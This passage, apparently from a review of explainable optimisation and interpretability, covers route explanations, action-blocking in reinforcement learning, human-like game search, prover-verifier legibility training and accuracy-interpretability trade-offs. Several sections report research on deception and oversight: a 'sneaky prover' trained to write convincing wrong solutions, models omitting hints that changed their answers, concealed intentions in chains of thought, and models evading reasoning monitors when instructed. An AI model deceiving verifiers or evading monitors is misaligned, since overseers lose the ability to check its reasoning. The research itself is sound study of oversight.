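Aigner and colleagues measured the trade-off on an artificial network and a real one, comparing each new situation with the five most similar past ones. To score a chosen route, they divided the smallest distance any route could have from the past routes by the chosen route's distance from them. A score of 1 means that no route is closer to the past ones, although even the closest route may differ from them considerably.

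The artificial network consisted of two grids of 36 junctions each, joined by three bridges. The researchers generated 50 past situations by adding random noise to the travel times. The fastest route already scored about 0.7 on average, and raising the score above 0.9 increased travel time by about 20%. When only the bridges counted as features, a perfect score increased travel time by about 10% on average, but usually the fastest route already used the same bridges as the most similar past ones.

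The real network covered part of Chicago, with 538 nodes and 1,287 road segments. Bus drivers collected 4,363 traffic speed records there in the spring of 2017. For each of 50 situations, the program considered only records from within half an hour of the same time of day. The fastest route scored about 0.75, and a route with a perfect score took less than 3% longer. The program needed a few seconds at most, so the problem's theoretical hardness was not an obstacle at this size.

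These losses are small because the test was favourable. The "past solutions" were shortest paths that the researchers had computed for earlier traffic, and a route that was optimal in similar traffic is likely to be nearly optimal today. Real drivers may follow habits instead. If the courier's colleagues had always used the south bridge, a route that fully resembled theirs would take 26 minutes instead of 20, or 30% more.

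Past decisions can also be unfair, so a rota that resembles earlier ones may keep giving the same people the unpopular shifts. Aigner and colleagues suggest adjusting the confidence values to steer the program away from unpopular or recent assignments, but they leave this for future work.

### Choosing what makes two situations similar

The method requires a choice of which features make two situations alike. *Feature Selection for Data-driven Explainable Optimization* (Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues, 2025) leaves that choice to an algorithm, which looks for a small set of features under which similar past situations had similar solutions. If drivers' choice of bridge depended on school holidays but not on temperature, the algorithm would keep school holidays and drop temperature. A new route can then be close to all the past routes it is compared with, because those routes are similar to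 each other.

Finding the best set of features is NP-complete in general, and an exact solver takes too long even on small problems. The researchers therefore use local search, which improves a set through small changes. On shortest-path problems with realistic data, they report that very few features are usually enough to explain a solution.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the features are meaningful. The 2023 paper gives the example of the feature "the route uses a road that leaves the starting point". Every route has this feature, so it makes every route perfectly explainable without giving the driver any useful information. When features are selected automatically from many candidates and there are few past cases, some feature will also probably match the drivers' choices by chance.

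### Removing actions from a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by repeatedly observing the current state, choosing an action, and receiving a reward and a new state. Its search space is a set of policies, or rules for choosing an action in each state. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that an expert can help an agent learn faster, for example by disallowing certain actions.

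*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to restrict an agent's actions without access to its code. A separate program sits between the agent and its environment. If the agent tries to step into a lava pit, for example, the program blocks the step, leaves the agent where it was and gives it a large negative reward, which makes it less likely to try the step again. Because the program treats the agent as a black box, it works with different learning algorithms, though it still limits the actions the agent can take.

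Whether the best policy remains available depends on how well the person can judge actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards, and suppose the person's estimates $Q_H(s,a)$ are never wrong by more than $\beta$. Abel and colleagues prove that she can remove every action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest one without removing the best action, because at worst she underrates the best action by $\beta$ and overrates another by $\beta$. Any remaining action is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best.

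Suppose she values three actions at 0.70, 0.62 and 0.45, with $\beta = 0.05$. The cut-off is 0.60, so she removes the third. If her errors are at most $\beta$, the third action's true value is at most 0.50, while the first's is at least 0.65. The second stays because its true value could be 0.67 and the first's only 0.65. But if the third action is really worth 0.80, her error is much larger than she assumed and she has removed the best action. The agent can never try that action in the real environment, so experience can't correct her mistake.

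The $4\beta$ limit is also weaker than Abel and colleagues state. They apply it to the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single action followed by optimal actions. An agent that loses $4\beta$ at every step can lose up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $400\beta$.

They tested the method on two simple tasks, with a program in place of the person. In Catcher, a game similar to Pong, they added a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast and blocked the actions that would incur it. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent did almost as well as the protected one, but its total reward over that period was about five times worse. In the other task, a simulated taxi had to take a passenger to a destination, and the program blocked attempts to drop the passenger anywhere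 else. Both learning algorithms they tried earned more reward with the block, and one solved the task after a few episodes.

In both tasks, the researchers knew that the blocked actions were bad. The experiments therefore show what correct advice can save, but not how often real advisers would remove useful actions. Larger environments also need a classifier that recognises every new dangerous action. Even a person may react too late, for instance when a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle.

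If a user is unsure which actions are bad, she can guide the agent without removing any. In potential-based reward shaping, she gives each state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$ for how promising it looks, and the agent receives an extra reward of $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long run, these extra rewards cancel out except for $-\phi$ of the starting state, which no action can change. The best policy therefore stays the same even if her numbers are wrong, though bad numbers may slow learning.

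### Search that stays near human moves

Instead of asking a person to judge actions, a program can learn from records how often people choose each one. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, use such a human policy $\tau$ to restrict game-playing programs. In one version of their method, the program chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

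$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected value of the program's move. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the program plays exactly like people and grows as the two policies move apart. The solution multiplies each human probability by a factor that grows with the move's value:

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

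Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is better, with a value of 0.6 against A's 0.5.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | How often the program plays B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.511 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 0.523 |
| 0.01 | more than 99.9% | 0.600 |

The program gives up most of the possible gain to stay close to human moves when $\lambda = 0.1$, but almost none of it when $\lambda = 0.01$. It is equally likely to choose either of the two moves when $\lambda$ is about 0.046.

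The rarer a good move is among people, the smaller $\lambda$ has to be for the program to find it. If people played B once in a million times, the program would play it about 2% of the time at $\lambda = 0.01$. If the human policy gave B a probability of exactly zero, the soft constraint would rule it out at every positive $\lambda$.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by simulating possible continuations. At each position, the search explores the move with the highest value of

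$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N(a)+1}$$

where $N(a)$ counts how often it has tried move $a$ and $N$ is the total for all moves. The second term favours moves that people often play, and its influence on a move shrinks as the search tries that move more. A larger $c$ keeps the program closer to human play. Other researchers had shown that this search approximately solves a similar penalised problem, with the KL divergence measured in the opposite direction. In the example, that change raises the share of B to 32% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and lowers it to 91% at $\lambda = 0.01$.

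### Playing strength and prediction of human moves

For chess, Jacob and colleagues started with three versions of Maia, each trained on about 10 million online games to imitate players at a given rating. For Go, they trained a similar network on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each program's top move matched the move a person played.

| Players | Imitation alone | Search, $c=5$ | Search, $c=2$ | Search, $c=0.5$ |
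|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search predicted people's moves slightly better than imitation alone, and in chess the gain was largest for the strongest players. This fits the idea that strong players plan ahead, which a network that only imitates their moves does not do. Prediction became worse when the search was only weakly constrained to stay close to human play.

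Search also made the programs much stronger. At some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the imitating network and still predicted human moves better than it did. These games don't show how much strength the restriction takes away, however, because the opponent used no search rather than unrestricted search. Jacob and colleagues also did not test the programs against people.

Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, gives a more direct comparison. In the version without messages, players write their orders at the same time, so the value of a move depends on what the others do. The program therefore updates every player's policy over many rounds and penalizes departures from human play. An average player would score one seventh, or 14.3%.

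At $\lambda = 0.1$, the program predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it predicted human orders about 6% better than search without the penalty and scored about 5% higher. In games against a mixture of eight programs, it scored 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best program without the penalty, a small gap given the standard error of 0.7 points on each score.

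A mild restriction can help here because success depends on predicting and cooperating with others. Jacob and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow local conventions even if it has calculated a better system. But the Diplomacy experiments didn't test completely unrestricted search. Even without the penalty, the program considered only up to 30 actions per player, drawn from those the imitating network rated most likely, so a strong action outside that list was unavailable at every $\lambda$. The program also evaluated positions with a network trained on human games.

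### What a program found without human games

AlphaGo Zero shows what a program can find outside the record of human play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program the rules of Go and let it learn entirely by playing against itself, starting from random moves. They also let it fill its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, a move that all previous programs had ruled out.

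For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on games played by human experts. It predicted expert moves with 60.4% accuracy, better than earlier programs, and initially played better than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training but remained worse at predicting human moves.

During its first training run of 4.9 million games over three days, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use. It later played previously unknown variations more often than these. It also learned ladders, a type of capture that human beginners learn early, much later in its training.

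The human-trained network in this comparison only imitated experts, whereas AlphaGo Zero also learned from winning and losing, so the comparison doesn't show that using human games always limits a program. An earlier program, AlphaGo Master, started from human games and then improved through self-play. It beat top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games did not limit it to human strength. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-designed features, so the margin doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. A program that only starts from human moves can still learn to play differently, whereas a permanent penalty for departing from those moves continues to discourage it from doing so.

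The courier firm can miss a faster route in the same way. Suppose a fourth bridge opens and cuts the trip to 18 minutes. No past route uses it, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ it scores 14 and loses to the middle bridge, which scores 11.5. The new route would have to take less than 13 minutes to win. If the firm adds the program's own routes to the record, the record will gain more trips over the middle bridge every day and still have none over the new one.

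Learning without human decisions requires a safe way to practise. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because a program can simulate Go exactly from its rules. A hospital cannot try millions of treatments on its patients, so its doctors' past decisions may be the best guide it has. However, human-regularised search depends on a large record of human play, whereas a method that needs only the rules can be adapted to games that people have hardly played.

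### Why resemblance is not yet an explanation

A driver who hears that colleagues took the same bridge on similar mornings learns that the choice is normal, but not why it was good or whether the reason still holds. Aigner and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not identify what makes a solution good. Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable Optimization* that an explanation must also clarify why the program rejected plausible alternatives and what trade-offs it made. For the driver, that would mean hearing that the program chose the familiar route even though the north bridge was one minute faster.

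Familiar plans may also make people less careful. Aydın and colleagues warn that people may trust a program too much when its output matches what they already believe. A plan chosen because it resembles past decisions will often match those beliefs, including mistaken ones.

The game experiments by Jacob and colleagues have a similar gap. They measured how well a program predicts people, but explainability in the sense used here depends partly on how well people predict the program. A program that predicts people well may also be easier for people to predict, since players know how others tend to play. Confirming this would require tests with people, like the timed ones Lage and colleagues ran.

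A program can also explain an unfamiliar plan without changing it. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025) presents an algorithm for explaining route selection. Aydın and colleagues describe this approach as giving a concise reason why a route that accounts for traffic differs from the one a driver would expect without traffic. The driver still gets the fastest route, but if the differences have many small causes, a short explanation will have to leave some out.

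## Training language models to write solutions that can be checked

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For a maths problem, a person can check this reasoning step by step, without comparing the answer with earlier ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and found that training for correct answers can make reasoning less legible.

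OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that a model rewarded only for correct final answers became much more accurate. But its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time in the study made nearly twice as many errors in judging these solutions as in judging less optimised ones.

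The effect of such training may depend on the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on correct answers with supervised training. On grade-school maths, a summary measure of legibility differed between the two methods by 0.24 for a Llama model and 0.17 for a Gemma model, but only 0.02 for a Qwen model.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

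To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues use a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover is instructed to play one of two roles. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

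The ideal result has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of its solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. Their proof assumes a prover that can represent any function from problems to solutions. No real network can do this, so in practice they look for approximate versions of both properties.

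Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and half of them are correct.
2. The prover starts again from its original state and practises both roles on a separate set of problems.
3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The next verifier then learns from these solutions too.

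The sneaky prover's mistakes become harder to spot over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but gives 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is correct, so a reader has to compare the steps with the problem to find the mistake.

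When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were accurate but poorly legible. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. Another possible reason is that a verifier able to solve the problem can judge a solution by its final answer alone, so training does little to reward clear steps.

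### How the reward restricts the prover

For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let $V'(z)$ be the verifier's score for solution $z$ minus the average score of its batch. The reward is

$$R(z) = \begin{cases} +V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0 \text{ and } z \text{ fits the role} \\ -V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0 \text{ and } z \text{ does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V'(z) \le 0 \end{cases}$$

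A solution fits the helpful role if its answer is correct and the sneaky role if its answer is wrong. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with an average score of 0.5:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Relative to the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong but plausible | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong and muddled | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 |

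This soft constraint can even favour a plausible mistake over a correct solution that the verifier cannot follow.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward under which a correct solution from the helpful prover always beats a wrong one, but training worked less well. The two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could probably tell good solutions from bad by style, without finding the mistakes. Under the first reward, a very small classifier could also tell the roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but by the last round it did no better than chance.

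### What people could check in 45 seconds

To find out whether the training also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions as correct or incorrect, with 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and left out four people who did no better than chance.

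People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds progressed. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and much more often correct. OpenAI reports that accuracy rose half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax.

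The contractors' judgements were used only to evaluate the result. During training, feedback on clarity came from the small verifier, which stood in for people, and feedback on correctness came from an answer key. People contributed indirectly, because the original models had learned from human-written derivations. It is encouraging that solutions written for a small model also suited people, given how often the simpler stand-ins in the studies by Lage and colleagues disagreed.

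The time limit probably accounts for some of the difference, since nobody can check a long solution, even a clear one, in 45 seconds. The researchers also had to exclude about a third of the problems in each round because all of a prover's solutions were correct or all were wrong. The evidence that sneaky solutions become harder for people to detect is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

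The method is also limited to problems with known answers and reasoning that people can put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but cannot explain. They tested only one fairly easy set of maths problems, so it is unclear whether legibility learned there carries over to other subjects.

### Separating the solver from the writer

Part of the legibility tax may arise because the model uses the same text to find the answer and to present it. Trying a problem in several ways can help the model find the answer but makes its solution harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggest that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its reasoning into a legible solution. Their figures may also overstate the tax, since the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, possibly because it shares its weights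 with the sneaky prover.

Kim and Lee tested the suggestion. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's text and writes a checkable version with the same final answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers, and a small verifier learns to distinguish them from correct ones. As in the original game, all the feedback comes from models and an answer key.

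On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of separation, because their version used different models and stopped after four rounds. Kim and Lee also point out that its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy.

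The experiment shows that the translator preserves accuracy, but not that people can check its solutions. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people and observed only that the texts became shorter and more structured. One of their examples shows that such a text can still omit a step the reader needs. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the translator gives 42 for yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 for today, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same steps and answers 126. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can be locally coherent and still leave out steps that only a strong model can fill in.

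### What the translated text explains

Separating the solver from the translator weakens the claim that the text shows how the model reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. They instruct the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. If the solver found the 168 books by calculating 4 × 42, or by making two mistakes that cancelled out, a translation that adds 42 and 126 would still count as faithful.

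For a maths problem, it may not matter whether the solution shows how the model reached its answer, because a valid proof establishes the answer whoever found it. Kirchner and colleagues separate legibility from explainability for this reason. A legible solution lets people check whether the answer is correct, while an explanation should describe the model's actual reasoning, even when that reasoning is wrong.

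A rejected job applicant needs to know why she was rejected. Suppose a program rejects her because of her postcode, and a translator writes a sensible paragraph about her lack of experience. She can check that she lacks experience, but not that this was the reason. The paragraph would mislead her in the same way as a feature attribution that looks right while the model relies on something else. A correct argument also doesn't show that the solver's method will work on the next problem.

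Faithfulness is still an argument for keeping the solver and translator separate. Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for how its chain of thought looks may teach it to hide its intentions. If the translator writes the explanation that users check, developers don't have to reward the solver for how its reasoning looks. They can keep that reasoning for investigators, since it is less readable but may be closer to what the solver did.

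### Rewarding reasoning that other models can continue

Another approach keeps a single text but rewards the model that writes it when the text is useful to other models. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three other models, the listeners, continue from each point without seeing the original answer. The first model earns a point whenever a listener reaches the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct, up to nine points per problem.

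To test faithfulness, the researchers added a hint to the question, such as a user's guess at the answer. If the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the hint. This test is more informative than comparing final answers because the researchers know one thing that influenced the model. The table gives simple averages over four sets of reasoning problems for two models.

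| Training | Qwen3: accuracy | Qwen3: hint mentioned | Phi-4: accuracy | Phi-4: hint mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Listeners, then answers separately | 53.0% | 68.4% | 53.0% | 59.2% |

Training for the listeners alone lowered accuracy, and combining both aims in one reward did poorly on both. The best compromise was to train for the listeners first and then adjust the model using only the words of its final answers. Accuracy was then 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points lower than with training for correct answers alone. The models still failed to mention the hint in about a third or more of the cases where it had changed their answer.

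In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) train a model by having it write solutions together with a weaker one. After each word, a coin toss decides which model writes the next, and the stronger model learns from the attempts that end in a correct answer. In their main example, the stronger model had learned to repeat each calculation in double angle brackets, a notation the weaker one did not use. Within 20 updates, the share of its solutions with this notation fell from 99% to 0%. Its accuracy when working alone fell from 39% to 33%, compared with 24% for the weaker model.

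This fall may come from the training method rather than from a legibility tax. When West and colleagues trained the stronger model in the same way without a partner, its accuracy still fell from 40% to 34%, even though it kept the notation. They suspect the method favours easy problems because it discards failed attempts. Learning from failures as well, and giving less weight to the partner's words, avoided much of the loss.

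The stronger model also switched from English to German within 50 updates when its partner wrote in German. No people took part. A solution that suits one weaker model may not suit a particular reader, just as one recruiter's restrictions may not suit another company.

### Why readable steps can mislead

Even when a model writes its own reasoning, readers may not be able to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. They restarted the model 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached that answer.

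In one model's solution to a geometry problem, two steps raised the possibility of an error. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that had to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but scored far below the best result possible given the measurement noise. Extra training helped considerably on solutions with wrong answers but much less on those with correct ones.

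A step with no measured effect may still be necessary. If the model would have added 42 and 126 anyway, restarting it just before the addition makes no difference, even though the answer depends on that step. The study therefore shows that readable text doesn't reveal where a solution could have gone another way, but it isn't evidence that the model ignores what it writes.

Developers' reports from 2026 suggest that written reasoning remains useful for monitoring but does not reliably show how a model reasons. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors of their reasoning when instructed to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card on a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models.

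## How much accuracy and generality are lost in practice

The prover-verifier game lowered accuracy by very different amounts in two studies that used different models. To isolate the effect of a restriction, researchers have to give the restricted and unrestricted learners the same data and equally careful tuning, then compare them on cases that neither has seen. The unrestricted learner will almost always fit the training examples at least as well, because it can return any model that the restricted one can.

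### Conditions for a fair comparison

Unequal tuning can change which model appears more accurate. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of generalised additive model. The explainable boosting machine builds its curves from many small trees, and IGANN builds them from neural networks. The boosting machine usually predicted better. An earlier study had found that IGANN could predict better, and Billa and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's settings, which did not let the boosting machine use joint terms for pairs of features.

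Researchers also need separate cases for choosing the settings and for measuring the result. Suppose a learner has 50 possible settings, each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 86% on a set of 200 cases by luck alone. A flexible learner often has more settings to try, so this bias can inflate its score more. Nested cross-validation avoids the bias by repeatedly setting aside part of the data for testing and tuning only on the rest. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) uses this method. It also reports the gap between training and test accuracy, which can differ between models that predict new cases equally well.

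The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which models are compared. Suppose boosted trees, which add up the answers of many small decision trees, classify 90% of new applicants correctly. The same learner limited to one feature per tree classifies 88% correctly, and a short list of rules 84%. Limiting each tree to one feature lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Replacing the boosted trees with the rule list lowers it by six, but part of that loss may come from the way the new learner searches rather than from the restriction.

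### The best accuracy at each level of readability

Readability comes in degrees, so Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, draw a whole curve. They assume that people take in a model one piece at a time. An interpretable step is a change small enough to explain at once, such as changing one coefficient of a formula or splitting one leaf of a tree. A path of $K$ steps leads from an empty model to the finished one, and its difficulty is

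$$\mathcal L_\gamma = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k\, c(m_k)$$

where $c(m_k)$ is the prediction error of the model after step $k$. The difficulty of a model is that of its easiest path. A path is difficult if it is long or if it passes through models that predict badly. With a large $\gamma$ the number of steps matters most, and with a small $\gamma$ the accuracy of the early steps does.

To draw the curve, a program minimises $c(m_K) + \lambda\mathcal L_\gamma$ for many values of $\lambda$. Each solution is a model that no other model beats on both accuracy and difficulty. (The method can miss points where the curve bends the wrong way.)

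Bertsimas and colleagues predict a child's age from height and body weight, which are strongly correlated, as an example. The best formula, in standardised units, is 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times body weight, with an error of 0.25. The table shows four paths with $\gamma = 1$.

| Steps | Error after each step | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Height with coefficient 1.27 | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| Height with 1.27, then body weight | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.8 |
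| Height with 2.12, then body weight | 1.13, 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Height with 1.70, then body weight, then height corrected to 2.12 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 1.3 |

The last two paths end at the same formula, so counting coefficients would not distinguish them. By this measure, the longer path is slightly easier because its first step is already a reasonable model.

The method was also applied to average test scores in Californian schools. An existing formula used only the percentage of pupils with subsidised lunches and had an error of 0.122. The error fell to 0.097 after four steps, which added the district's income, the share of pupils learning English and spending per pupil, and corrected the original coefficient. The best possible linear formula had an error of 0.095, so closing the remaining gap of 0.002 would have made the formula much less readable.

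Bertsimas and colleagues do not report a test on unseen schools, where the curve may reverse direction as estimation error grows. The difficulty score is also a proxy, like tree depth, and nobody timed readers to find the right $\gamma$.

### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. She writes that complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones on such data once it is well prepared. A large Rashomon set, meaning many models with close to the best accuracy, would explain this because it is likely to contain a simple model.

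Rudin also argues that a test on a fixed dataset leaves out an important benefit of readable models, which is that people notice errors in the data, fix them and train the model again. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, where the records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed false assumptions about the data, and the most accurate final predictors were sparse models built on features from this process. But an opaque learner could also use the improved features, so a fair comparison has to give them to both kinds of learner.

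Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS learned three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Their rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS.

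But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison doesn't show that three rules match the best model an unrestricted learner could find. Studies that Rudin cites are more relevant because they found standard and interpretable learners about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

Rudin denies only that the trade-off is necessary. Her claim can hold even if readable models are less accurate on average across many datasets, as long as someone who works hard enough on a particular problem can usually find a readable model that is just as good. She writes that she has not yet come across a high-stakes application that needs a black box.

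### Why images and text are different

Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the stronger claim that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult vision benchmarks.

The loss depends largely on which part of the model has to be readable. A split in a decision tree tests one feature, but a single pixel means little when a bird can appear anywhere in a photograph. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) cites this limitation as the reason trees do not outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. Designers can turn the pixels into named concepts first, but Koh and colleagues' concept models used an opaque network for that step and still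 lost accuracy when classifying birds.

The loss of accuracy can be close to zero when only the final step has to be readable and the list of concepts is good. But models with only a readable final step don't let a person follow the whole route from the pixels to the answer, so their accuracy doesn't show that this stricter requirement can be met with little loss. Text raises the same problem, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

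### Comparisons on tables of records

Most large comparisons use tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining loss can still be noticeable. If guessing is right 50% of the time and a complex model 90%, a simple model with nine tenths of the complex model's improvement over guessing is right 86% of the time, so it makes 14 mistakes per hundred cases instead of 10.

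*XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1 for each of seven datasets, from which one can calculate average gaps. For each class, F1 combines the share of predicted members that are correct with the share of true members that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average over the classes, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Average score | Average gap to XGBoost | Smallest and largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.827 | | |
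| XNNTab | 0.809 | 0.019 | −0.002 to 0.064 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.806 | 0.021 | −0.001 to 0.072 |
| Random forest | 0.785 | 0.043 | 0.003 to 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.758 | 0.069 | 0.015 to 0.190 |
| Logistic regression | 0.580 | 0.247 | 0.015 to 0.616 |

Logistic regression's average is so low because it failed badly on three datasets; on the other four, its average gap was about 0.06. A company therefore learns more from one test on its own data than from the average. XNNTab, which the paper introduces, uses a sparse autoencoder to break a neural network's internal features into more readable ones. It nearly closes the gap, but it is readable only if people understand the features it learns.

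Some models are less restricted than additive models but more restricted than boosted trees. CALM, the method in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), lets a feature have different curves under different conditions. For example, the hour of the day might affect bicycle hire differently on working days and at weekends. Across 24 datasets, CALM closed a median of 37% of the accuracy gap between additive models and XGBoost when predicting numbers, and 31% when predicting classes. On a bicycle-hire dataset, it closed 62% of the gap at its default depth. Deeper trees raised this to 85% but roughly doubled the number of conditional effects a reader has to follow.

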